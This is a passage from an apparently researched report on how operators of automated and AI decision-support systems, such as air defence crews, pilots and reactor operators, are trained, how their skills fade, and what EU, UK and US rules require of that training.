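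Whether such a fall would outweigh the tool's benefit depends on how often a clinic uses the tool. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 points. By a rough calculation, a clinic that gained 8.1 points with the tool and lost 6 without it would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used the tool in over 43% of examinations. But doctors in those trials may already have been performing worse than usual without AI. If so, the gain over their original level might be only about 2 points, and the clinic would need to use the tool in more than 74% of examinations.

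Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, later told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect and that deskilling had no established solution. A trial could introduce AI at different centres in random order and count detections at all of them throughout.

### Practising, testing and rehearsing on paper

In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) compared three kinds of refresher training in three experiments. They taught 240 engineering students to start a simulated plant that separates waste water into fresh water and gas, and analysed the results of 226. In the first experiment, the students learned a fixed sequence of 13 steps. In the second, the last steps depended on a temperature reading, and in the third, the students had to carry out two sequences at once.

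A week after training, a quarter of the students in each experiment practised by starting the plant four times with the manual. Another quarter were tested on a single attempt without it. The third group did "symbolic rehearsal", putting the steps in order, filling in gaps and finding errors in a written procedure, without running the plant. The rest had no refresher. In the third week, everyone had to start the plant without help.

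| Refresher in week 2 | Mistakes, fixed sequence | Mistakes, sequence with a choice | Mistakes, two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Test without the manual | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

The percentages are the share of possible mistakes that students made. Students without a refresher had made 11%, 25% and 27% at the end of training, so their performance seems to have worsened greatly in two weeks, although the comparison exaggerates the loss because the researchers used each student's best attempt at the end of training but the first attempt in week 3.

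Across the three experiments, students who had any refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice worked better than the test. This surprised researchers who expect testing to strengthen memory more than further study. But the practice group started the plant four times and the test group once, so the comparison does not show that practice is better when people make the same number of attempts.

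Rehearsing the steps on paper (symbolic rehearsal) reduced mistakes about as much as taking the test, but it did not always enable people to run the plant. In the second experiment, the rehearsal group averaged less than 1 litre of purified gas in week 3, compared with 160 litres for the test group and 106 for the practice group. All groups had averaged at least 350 litres at the end of training. Presumably, one wrong setting can spoil a start-up even when most of the other steps are correct. A written quiz on a tool's procedures may therefore help operators remember the steps, but it is a poor check of whether they can still carry them out.

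Frank and Kluge acknowledge that their results cover only novices, over weeks rather than months. *What should I do now?* reports a workplace study in which 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after practising emergencies in virtual reality. Neither study tested experienced operators, so neither shows how much refresher training they need.

### Calculating when a refresher is due

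Regulators often set requalification intervals, but trainers who can choose an interval need to know how fast performance falls and what level is acceptable. In a hypothetical example, operators finish training with 95% of their decisions correct, and the standard is 80%. Without practice, the percentage halves every 12 months, so after *t* months it is 95 × 0.5^(*t*/12). It falls to 80% when *t* = 12 × log₂(95/80), so the first refresher is due after about 3 months.

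The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | First refresher due after |
|---|---|
| Performance halves every 12 months | 3.0 months |
| Performance halves every 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Performance halves every 24 months | 6.0 months |
| Performance halves every 12 months, but the standard is 90% | 0.9 months |
| Performance falls towards 60%, losing half of the remaining distance every 12 months | 9.7 months |

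The last row may be more realistic for many skills, because people rarely forget everything. They may still recognise easy cases or guess correctly between two options. If performance falls from 95% towards 60%, it takes almost ten months to reach 80%, even though the half-life is still 12 months. A trainer who tested people only at the end of the course could not tell these two curves apart. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that people who meet a high standard at the end of training may fail to meet it some months later.

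Each skill also needs its own forgetting curve. In Casner's study, the pilots could still control the aircraft by hand but struggled to navigate, so an average of the two scores would have hidden the navigation problem. An average across operators can mislead too. If the standard is 80% and a group averages exactly that, about half of its members may be below it. If each person has to meet the standard, the refresher has to come before the average falls that far.

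People usually forget a skill more slowly after relearning it. Frank and Kluge draw on Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's theory that learned skills stay in memory but become harder to retrieve. In this theory, a refresher makes the skill easier to retrieve, which takes less time than learning it from the beginning. In a 1979 study by Bahrick, cited by Arthur and colleagues, people with earlier training remembered more in the long term than people without it, although both groups had performed equally well immediately after the latest training.

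Suppose that each refresher in the invented example brings performance back to 95% and doubles the time performance takes to halve. The first refresher is due after 3 months, the second 6 months later and the third 12 months after that. Operators would need three refreshers in the first 21 months, compared with seven at a fixed three-month interval. The doubling is only an assumption, and trainers would have to check it.

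One way to measure how fast skills fade is to test some operators after three months, others after six and others after a year, without warning or help. Testing the same people every time would give misleading results, because each test is also practice. Sauer's participants may have improved over eight months partly for this reason.

### Intervals for explanations, procedures and failures

The research gives little support for repeating the full explanation of a tool on a fixed schedule. Sauer's participants knew at least as much about the system after eight months as before, although the questions they had answered may have helped. A short quiz can show what operators have forgotten, and an instructor can then explain only those points again. A change in how the tool works is a stronger reason to repeat the full explanation than the passage of time.

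Procedures need hands-on practice, and new operators may need it within weeks. Operators who confirm or reject classifications on every shift already practise those steps, so a refresher can concentrate on actions they rarely perform in live work, such as stopping an engagement or switching to a backup when the tool fails.

Casner's results suggest that when operators practise the task without the tool, they should practise the thinking more often than the physical control. Air defence operators would get this practice from regular simulator sessions with the tool's classifications hidden. They should then see the correct answers, because unaided practice did not prevent the fall in detection that Budzyń and colleagues reported.

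Rehearsing failures may need yet another interval, but the evidence for this is the thinnest. In the Berlin experiments, people who saw the tool fail checked it more carefully for the next few hours, but nobody tested them months later. Repeating the same failure is unlikely to be enough. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the faults no better than the others. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Trainers should therefore vary the failures. They could measure how long the effect lasts by planting an unannounced error in simulator sessions one, three and six months after the training, using different crews each time.

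## Training for decisions made in seconds or minutes

Operators may remember everything they learned and still be unable to use it in the time they have. In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) prefer Gary Klein's account of how experts decide in fast-moving battles. Something on the screen reminds an expert of an earlier situation and an action that worked in it. The expert imagines how the same action would turn out this time, and takes it unless something seems wrong. Military textbooks teach officers to list options, choose and weight criteria, and score each option against them, but Hawley and Mares consider it largely a myth that officers decide this way in fast-moving battles.

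If Klein is right, a fast decision depends heavily on the cases an operator has already seen, so training has to supply the rare ones. Quick recognition can also be wrong, because an operator who expects an attack may see one that isn't happening.

Operators therefore need checks as well as experience, but they have time for only a few. As an invented example, suppose a crew has 35 seconds to find out whether an approaching aircraft is harmless. The crew has four possible checks, each of which settles the question only some of the time.

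| Check | Time needed | Chance of settling the question |
|---|---|---|
| See whether the aircraft is climbing or descending | 5 seconds | 20% |
| Repeat the friend-or-foe query | 10 seconds | 30% |
| Challenge the pilot by radio | 20 seconds | 40% |
| Look through the airline timetable | 30 seconds | 45% |

If the checks succeed or fail independently, the three quickest together have a 66% chance of giving an answer. A crew that starts with the timetable has time for only one other check, of the aircraft's height, and those two together have a 56% chance. The order matters even more if the crew has less time than it expected. After 15 seconds, a crew that started with the two quickest checks has a 44% chance of having an answer, while a crew that started with the timetable is still reading it.

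Nobody can work out the order of the checks during an attack, so crews have to learn and rehearse it beforehand. They can also divide the work. If one person reads the timetable while another makes the other three checks, their chance of getting an answer rises to 82%. Better still, they can study the timetable before the watch begins.

### The Vincennes shooting

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner flew for seven minutes. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the captain had less than five minutes to decide how to respond to it. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was manoeuvring hard to keep the other pointed at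 the boats.

The crew made two mistakes about the aircraft. An operator queried its transponder and received a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not sending that code, which may have come from another aircraft. The equipment picked up replies from a chosen distance, which the operator had set to the airfield and had to adjust by hand as the airliner moved away. One officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner, but nobody else in the combat centre questioned the F-14 label.

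Then a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. But it was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Three others shared the mistaken belief, though it is unclear whether they had reached it independently. The captain decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

The ship's sensors had recorded the flight accurately. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that investigators concluded stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. In Klein's terms, the crew had recognised the situation as an attack and then fitted new information to that judgement.

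A ten-second check of the altitude might have saved the airliner, though at five or six miles a minute the aircraft would have come about a mile closer in that time. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that either the mistake about altitude or the one about the aircraft's code had been decisive. An attacker could also have climbed or sent a civilian code, and this aircraft was heading for the ship and not answering warnings. But Crowe was not a detached judge, since he had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. His opinion also cannot be tested, because it concerns what the captain would have done with better information.

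Even so, Crowe recommended that a senior officer confirm any report that changes the crew's understanding of the situation just as the captain is about to fire. He also suggested that the Navy consider displaying the words "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screen. Crews could rehearse the confirmation until it took a few seconds, and the new display would shorten it further.

### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

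McCarthy, Johnston and Paris explain in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* that the Vincennes shooting and an attack on the US frigate Stark the year before led the Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). An Iraqi aircraft had hit the Stark with missiles, and the ship's crew had not fired in their own defence, so the Navy could not solve its problem just by teaching crews to be slower to shoot.

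One method the programme developed was stress exposure training. Trainees first learn how stress affects people, for example by narrowing their attention. They then practise the task and ways of coping, and finally rehearse both while instructors gradually add noise, workload and time pressure. In a 1996 meta-analysis of 37 studies, Teri Saunders and colleagues found that a closely related method, stress inoculation, reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. This supports the general approach, but an average over many kinds of task cannot show how many mistaken launches the training would prevent.

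*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes another method, a course in critical thinking. Trainees build a story that explains what an aircraft is doing, look for evidence that conflicts with it, examine the assumptions they need to explain the conflict away, and plan for being wrong. Before doing any of this, they judge whether delay is too dangerous. If it is, they should act immediately. Otherwise, they should stop to think if the situation is unfamiliar and a mistake would have serious consequences.

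An officer with this training might have asked why an F-14 preparing to attack would climb along an airliner's route. But officers who learn to question their first impressions might also become hesitant. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, reports an Army experiment in which such training did not lower officers' confidence in their evaluations or make them oversensitive to new information. These results ease the concern about hesitation, but the officers' confidence doesn't show whether their evaluations were right.

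Team training dealt with what crew members told each other and how they corrected mistakes. After a simulated battle, the team discussed examples of good and poor teamwork, with an instructor leading the first discussion and the team's own commander the next. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith describe a problem that suits this method well. The exercise rules required a crew to confirm that an aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, but near a coast the aircraft could be close enough to attack before it left. Inexperienced officers often mishandled this. By pausing a replay at that point, they could agree on what to do next time, when they would have only seconds.

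In an experiment published in 1999 by Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, teams that learned to change how they coordinated under stress performed better than a control group. Johnston and colleagues report that the programme's methods also improved performance in earlier experiments, most of which used teams of three or five people.

Teaching all the methods would have taken about 12½ hours. For a final experiment, Johnston and colleagues cut the training to 5½ hours: 2½ on decision-making, half an hour on teamwork and 2½ of team exercises. They prioritized decision-making and teamwork over stress management. They planned to compare eight six-person teams that had this training with eight that did not. But the trained teams would also have a new decision-support display, so the experiment could not show how much of any difference between the groups came from the training.

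### Collision warnings and the Überlingen accident

A pilot who hears a collision warning has no time to work out what the other aircraft is doing. The traffic advisory only prepares the crew, who should not manoeuvre until a resolution advisory follows. They then normally have 5 seconds to start responding, but only about half as long if the system later strengthens or reverses its command. Once the danger has passed, they return to the altitude air traffic control assigned them.

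In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the airliner's collision avoidance system (ACAS) issued an instruction to climb, while the cargo aircraft's ACAS issued one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed ACAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people (Fortune, 2015).

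When both aircraft have working ACAS, the systems exchange signals so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other a command to descend. The controller did not know what the systems had commanded. A pilot who understands this has a good reason to follow ACAS even when the controller seems to have a better view of the traffic. German investigators found that the rules and instructions on ACAS at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Russian crew had to choose between ACAS and the controller in a few seconds. Regulators have since settled that pilots should follow ACAS, and the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) repeats this rule.

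Pilots don't need an explanation during the warning because instructors can give them one beforehand. Explaining beforehand matters most for commands that look wrong. For example, ACAS sometimes tells a crew to climb through the height of an aircraft above them because it calculates that the two aircraft will then pass farther apart. A pilot who has never met such a "crossing" command may well hesitate.

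Teaching the rule has not been enough, however. EUROCONTROL analysed radar recordings of 1,184 warnings in the busiest part of European airspace over 12 months. According to FlightGlobal, only 38% of crews were following the first command correctly after eight seconds. Nearly 24% had not followed it, and 33% had moved in the opposite direction. Crews did much better with warnings that lasted at least 12 seconds, but still flew almost a third of them incorrectly, and a larger share overreacted. In the latest version of the study, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) also conclude that crews often do not fly the commands correctly. They add that some aircraft fly every day with the system out of service or set to give only traffic advisories.

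These figures do not necessarily mean that compliance has fallen, though they look much worse than those from an earlier EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights. In that study, Fortune reported, about 25% of pilots responded wrongly to the first warning and 36% to a follow-up. The results depend heavily on how soon analysts check the response after the command and what they count as correct. Radar also records what the aircraft did, but not why. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that its later study could not directly determine whether the wrong responses had made flying less safe.

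Lack of any recent training explains few of the failures. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, named after the most common version of ACAS, only about 5% of pilots who had not followed a command reported no training in the previous five years. The content of the training may matter more, since airlines included crossing commands only about 30% of the time. To test this, researchers would also need to survey pilots who had followed their commands and compare the two groups' training.

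IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the international federations of controllers and pilots, calls for better recurrent training. Airlines can also use recorded flight data to compare each crew's response with the TCAS command. IATA, the airline association, published guidance on this with EUROCONTROL in 2022 and planned to add the measurements to its airlines' shared dashboard in 2025. Pilots rarely receive these commands, so a record of how they flew one could be valuable feedback.

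Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* instead promotes having the autopilot fly the manoeuvre or the flight director show the pilot how to fly it. This suits a task with one correct response and almost no time to respond. Pilots would still have to practise flying the manoeuvre by hand in case the autopilot is unavailable.

### A desktop trainer for Patriot crews

Patriot crews face a wider range of decisions, and the US Army has tried to teach new crew members how experts approach them. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings built a computer course around nine kinds of situation that experienced soldiers had described (*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, 2017). In one, the system has misclassified a track. In another, equipment fails during an attack, and the crew must decide whether to repair it or keep fighting.

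Trainees see a series of still radar pictures, with the relevant facts arranged under headings such as the mission, the enemy and the time available. They choose or rank possible actions and mark the facts that influenced them. The program compares their answers with those agreed on by a panel of Patriot specialists. The course has one basic, one intermediate and three advanced modules. Trainees get less help as the problems become harder.

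For a ranked answer, the program takes the difference between the trainee's and the panel's ranking of each option, squares it and adds up the results. In an example with five options, identical rankings score 0 and the worst possible answer scores 26. The program labels a score of 2 (8% of the maximum) "similar" to the panel's answer, 8 (31%) "related" and 24 (92%) "dissimilar". This is a reasonable way to mark problems without a certain answer, but it measures agreement with experts, not whether the decision would have worked. Some soldiers disagreed with the panel, partly because their own units had different procedures.

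Twenty soldiers tested the course, spending an average of 2 hours and 13 minutes on it. Thirteen were tactical control assistants. None were commissioned officers, although the course was also meant for new tactical control officers, who usually make the firing decisions. Average scores were 76% on the basic module, 64% on the intermediate one, and 53%, 42% and 48% on the advanced ones. Because the modules became harder, the scores cannot show whether the soldiers were learning or getting worse.

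The evidence of improvement comes from the soldiers' ratings of their own skills, which rose significantly in 6 of 11 areas after the course. The average rating for prioritizing tasks rose from 3.9 to 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 7. The average for dealing with misclassified tracks, the problem behind the shooting down of the British Tornado in 2003, rose from 3.7 to 4.3, which was not statistically significant. There was no control group, and people who have just taken a two-hour course may expect to have improved. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the soldiers would make better decisions in operations.

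The course also had no deadline for decisions, because its designers put proficiency before speed. The course may well give trainees experience of situations they would otherwise take years to meet, but they still have to learn to recognise those situations within seconds on a moving display. A useful trial would give some new crews this course and others as many hours of ordinary drills, then test everyone on unfamiliar attacks in a full simulator.

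### What crews said they lacked

Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, reviewed earlier research and grouped the causes of Patriot crews' misjudgements into lack of expertise, skill decay and poor coordination. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, who ranked eight problems by how much harm they could do to a mission.

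An incomplete understanding of how the system works received the highest average score for harm, 6.9 out of 8, while automation bias scored only 3.0. Most of the soldiers believed that the Army's emphasis on the dangers of automation bias had taught them not to accept a firing recommendation uncritically. The warrant officers, the system's technical specialists, were more worried about it. They may be right, since people who trust a system too much are unlikely to notice.

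Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, particularly on deployment. Crews often worked out how to share tasks by trial and error during exercises. This is a weakness in high-tempo work, where someone may have to take over a colleague's job without warning. Drzymala and colleagues recommend teaching crew coordination before the exercises begin, training people in each other's roles, and explaining why the system behaves as it does instead of adding procedures. They did not test these recommendations.

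They also point out that Patriot operators on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, but seldom practise long periods of monitoring beforehand. A trainee who starts an exercise knows an attack is coming soon. On deployment, the same person may have to make a decision in under a minute after ten uneventful hours.

### Does longer preparation help?

In 2006, Hawley and colleagues compared how long people took to qualify for four jobs that involve directing or defending against aircraft.

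| Job | Time to qualify | How they spent it |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months | About 4 months on a course, then as little as 4 in a unit |
| US Patriot control assistant | About 9 months | 19 weeks on a course, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months | About 15 months on courses and 16 in units |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

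Even without counting time in units, the Israeli officers spent almost four times as long on courses as the American officers. More than half of the American assistants' course covered maintenance, while the Israelis' control training dealt only with air battles.

But the comparison does not show that longer training leads to better decisions, because Hawley and colleagues did not compare how often the four groups made mistakes. They say that neither the Israeli nor the air traffic control programme is necessarily right. The programmes also differed in much more than length. Israeli forces chose their officer candidates from the best sergeants and removed anyone who failed a periodic examination from alert duty. Applicants to become controllers had to pass aptitude tests, and academy trainees had about two instructors each. Any of these practices could improve decisions without an extra month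 of training.

Air traffic controllers also get more real practice than Patriot crews. They direct traffic every day and soon see the results, while a Patriot crew may never face a real attack. An extra year in a Patriot unit could mean hundreds of hours of varied simulator battles, or mostly routine work. The Army could learn more by testing crews on the same unfamiliar scenarios after 9, 18 and 30 months, provided it also tracked people who left or failed.

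### When to drill and when to teach judgement

Hawley and Mares recommend training crews in two stages. Crews first master ordinary situations in which things are what they seem, and then practise ambiguous ones. The Army's basic certification of Patriot crews covered only the first stage, and specialists Hawley and Mares interviewed compared it to a learner's permit. The two stages need different exercises, because crews can repeat a drill until they are fast, but trainees start to recognise a battle scenario after about three uses and play to win the exercise.

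Drill works best when the right response is nearly always the same and a needless response does little harm. Collision warnings meet both conditions, since an unnecessary climb usually disturbs traffic only slightly. Operators trained by drill are also less vulnerable to distraction, as Hockey and colleagues found when they added noise to the simulated spacecraft cabin.

Firing a missile is different because the right response varies and a mistake can kill hundreds of people. Crews should still drill parts of the task, such as repeating a friend-or-foe query, confirming whether an aircraft is climbing, and stopping a launch. But drills should not make the decision to fire automatic. If every fast, unidentified track in the exercises turns out to be hostile, crews are in effect practising shooting at all such tracks.

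Flexible problem solving is suitable when operators have at least a minute or so to decide, particularly if the evidence conflicts. It also suits planning before a watch and review afterwards. A crew that has already discussed how a late airliner would look on its screen needs much less time to consider that possibility when one appears.

Some decisions leave too little time for either approach to be safe. Suppose a Patriot crew has 10 seconds to respond to a friendly jet that the computer has classified as a missile. If they followed a drill, they would fire, and they would hardly have time to work through the competing explanations. Their commanders have more time to decide before the shift whether the threat justifies letting crews fire on the computer's classification alone. Exercises for fast-paced work should therefore include commanders and make them choose the operating mode and the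 rules for firing before anyone knows what will appear on the screen.

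## What laws and training programmes require

In the United States, nuclear reactor operators have to pass a practical test every year. An EU company that uses AI to sort job applicants has to help its staff learn about AI, but it does not have to test them. Cost or a past disaster may have shaped rules like these as much as research did.

### The weaker duty of AI literacy in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. From February 2025, Article 4 required both to ensure "to their best extent" that staff who use AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Act uses the term "operator" for these organisations and others in the supply chain, not for the individual using the system.

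The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the old and new wording together. The change took effect on 27 July 2026. Legislators explained that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller companies.

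Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires employers to take account of what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Article 4 does not set a test or a training interval, or mention retraining after an update. A general lecture might satisfy it, even if it did not cover the errors of the tool the staff use.

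The old wording was not much stricter about testing. In guidance from 2025, the European Commission said that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough, but that Article 4 did not require employers to measure what their staff knew. The new wording is weaker mainly because it drops the word "sufficient", which gave an authority some basis for arguing that a company had taught its staff too little.

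### Human oversight of high-risk systems

The Act sets further requirements for overseeing high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide which emergency patients to treat first. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret outputs correctly, and override or stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

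These requirements match the operator's tasks well. The mention of authority matters, as the Gettysburg shooting showed. But the articles do not specify how an employer should establish that someone is competent. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since a warning was not enough in the Berlin experiments.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the delay is 12 months, to August 2028, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Until the duties apply, an employer in the EU has to follow only the softened Article 4, unless another law covers the job.

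The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, which is a change by the provider that affects the system's compliance or purpose. It doesn't explicitly require the deployer to retrain or retest operators. An update too small to count as a substantial modification could still change which outputs an operator should doubt.

### What the UK regulator wants staff to learn

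The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has described the content of training in more detail. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, says that people who use a system's results should learn the basics of machine learning and the limits, benefits and risks of automated decision support. They should also learn to manage two opposite biases, relying on the system too much and distrusting it too much, though few other rules mention distrust.

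In its separate guidance on AI and data protection, the ICO says that people who review a system's outputs should be able to anticipate when and why the system may be wrong. They should also know roughly how often this happens and how their own expertise is meant to complement the system's, and be able to explain why they accepted or rejected an output. The ICO adds that training achieves little if reviewers fear a penalty for overriding the system.

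UK law requires extra safeguards for significant decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. If reviewers approve nearly everything and cannot show that they considered the decisions, the ICO may treat those decisions as fully automated. Its audit materials suggest "mystery shopping", in which someone feeds misleading data into the process to see whether the reviewer objects. This resembles the planted errors in the Berlin experiments, but it takes place during reviewers' normal work.

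The ICO's guidance is advice on how to comply with the law, and it recommends refresher training only "where appropriate". The ICO put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions.

### European aviation guidance on when to explain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses explanations during use more directly in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team. Under the guidance, the developer should first determine whether the user needs an explanation for each output that matters to a task.

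If the user needs an explanation of the system's output, EASA wants the developer to suit the amount of detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and how far people generally trust the system. The timing should depend on how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how the explanation would affect the operation. Users should be able to ask for more detail. The system should also indicate how reliable its output is, and developers should check that the explanation is valid.

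This approach allows a collision warning to give no reason during the manoeuvre if pilots learned the reasons beforehand. It would also allow a flight-planning tool to give an experienced dispatcher less detail than a new dispatcher. EASA does not specify a number of seconds or a maximum length, so a developer has to find these by testing the display with users.

It is less clear how trust should affect the amount of detail. A crew that trusts a tool may find routine explanations tiresome, but may also have the greatest need for a reason to doubt a particular output. Reported trust was also a poor guide to checking in the Berlin experiments.

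EASA treats training and display as connected. It asks developers to state what expertise they assume users have, and wants training to cover what to do when the system reports low confidence or conditions outside those it was designed for. A warning about unusual output helps little if the crew has not learned how to respond. But EASA's guidance is for developers seeking approval and does not set a schedule for training crews.

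### US rules for autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the main rule on training for such systems is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The White House's June 2026 order to update the directive also requires annual reviews afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington research organisation. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline for the update in early September. The 2023 text, which the update is meant to replace, already covers training at several points.

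The Department of Defense requires each armed service to certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities and in the doctrine and procedures for using it. This training goes further than a general AI course. It must help operators and their commanders, who decide which mode a crew will use, understand how the system's autonomy works and what its limits are in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.

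The directive does not specify how a service should test operators, what score is good enough or when operators should requalify. Services must "periodically" review the courses and procedures, but not the people who took them. A certificate can therefore mean only that someone completed a course. The crews in both the Patriot and the Gettysburg shootings had been judged ready before the shootings.

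The rules for testing software are much more specific. After a change, testers must check that critical safety features still work, identify any new operating states, and test each one. The directive does not require anyone to test whether operators understand the new states. Commanders must use a weapon in a way consistent with its operators' training, so they would have reason to object if an update made that training obsolete, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

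The strictest check on training comes before a new autonomous weapon enters service. Three senior officials must verify that its training, displays and procedures "have been demonstrated" to let people exercise appropriate judgement. This review does not cover operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects such as missiles rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit that exemption. The services must still train and certify its crews, but the senior officials do not have to verify the result.

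The directive covers only some decision-support tools. It includes software that identifies targets, points them out to an operator or ranks them as part of a weapon system, but excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data and chooses targets should count as an autonomous weapon once it can do so without further human intervention. If the Pentagon accepted this, the training duties would apply to the software as well as the missile. CSIS also wants such software included in exercises from the start, so that procedures develop along with it.

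Training matters even more when only doctrine and policy keep a weapon from acting alone, as Just Security notes is true of some semi-autonomous weapons. A crew that misunderstands those rules could remove the last human decision, much as the order to ready the Patriot launchers did in 2003. A defence official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. The missing test is therefore more serious for operators, who may be held responsible for a system without having shown that they understand it.

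Britain has a broader policy, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, which was issued in November 2024 and covers AI throughout defence. It builds on an earlier principle that the relevant people must understand a system and its outputs. In Australia, an article on the army's professional development site, The Cove, offers units draft procedures for AI targeting because formal doctrine has not yet appeared. Both examples suggest that armed forces are adopting these tools faster than they are deciding what crews must be able to do with them.

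### Recurrent tests for reactor operators and pilots

Nuclear power has a much older training system. Under the US rule as it stood in 2025, licensed reactor operators go through repeated requalification programmes of no more than 24 months each. Each programme includes a comprehensive written examination, and operators take an operating test every year. The test normally includes simulated emergencies in a replica of their own control room, along with individual tasks.

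Section 55.59 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations lists events that nuclear reactor operators should practise, some every year and the others every two years. These include instrument failures and a malfunction in the automatic control of the reactor's power. Operators can use a simulator to practise events that would be unsafe to practise in the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may instead approve a programme based on a systematic analysis of the job, but operators must still take the examinations. Operators who do badly get additional training.

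To keep a licence active, an operator must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. This keeps operators familiar with the control room but gives them little practice at handling emergencies. When the plant's design or procedures change, the training programme has to make sure operators know about the change.

Airline rules also combine recent experience with tests. A US airline captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months and complete either a check or approved simulator training every six months. First officers need a check or simulator training every 12 months, and at least every 24 months this must be a proficiency check or a simulated flight from start to finish. Both must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Some airlines follow a different cycle under an alternative FAA-approved programme.

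US airline pilots must also practise certain tasks in a full flight simulator, including hand-flown departures and arrivals and flight with unreliable airspeed readings. Nearly all the pilots in Casner's study struggled with unreliable airspeed readings. EU airlines must check pilots' proficiency every six months, and EASA's accepted way of meeting the rules covers all major system failures over three years. This exposes pilots to more kinds of failure than a fixed annual exercise would.

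Even this system depends on someone deciding correctly what pilots need to know, and the FAA initially let pilots move to the 737 MAX without simulator training. A pass in the regular check may also overstate how well a pilot would handle an emergency on an ordinary flight. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies from their regular training, such as a stall or an engine failure during take-off. The pilots did well when an emergency was presented as it was in training, but they responded more slowly and less consistently when it came unexpectedly.

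### Informing people and testing them

The newer AI rules mainly require organisations to give people information or training, while the nuclear and airline rules also require people to show what they can do.

| Rule | Test of the operator | Repetition | After a system change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | None | No interval | No specific duty |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 | Competence required, but no set test | No interval | New assessment of the system after a substantial modification |
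| ICO guidance | Suggests misleading test cases | Refreshers "where appropriate" | Keep the training up to date |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Service certifies training | Periodic review of the courses | New tests of the system |
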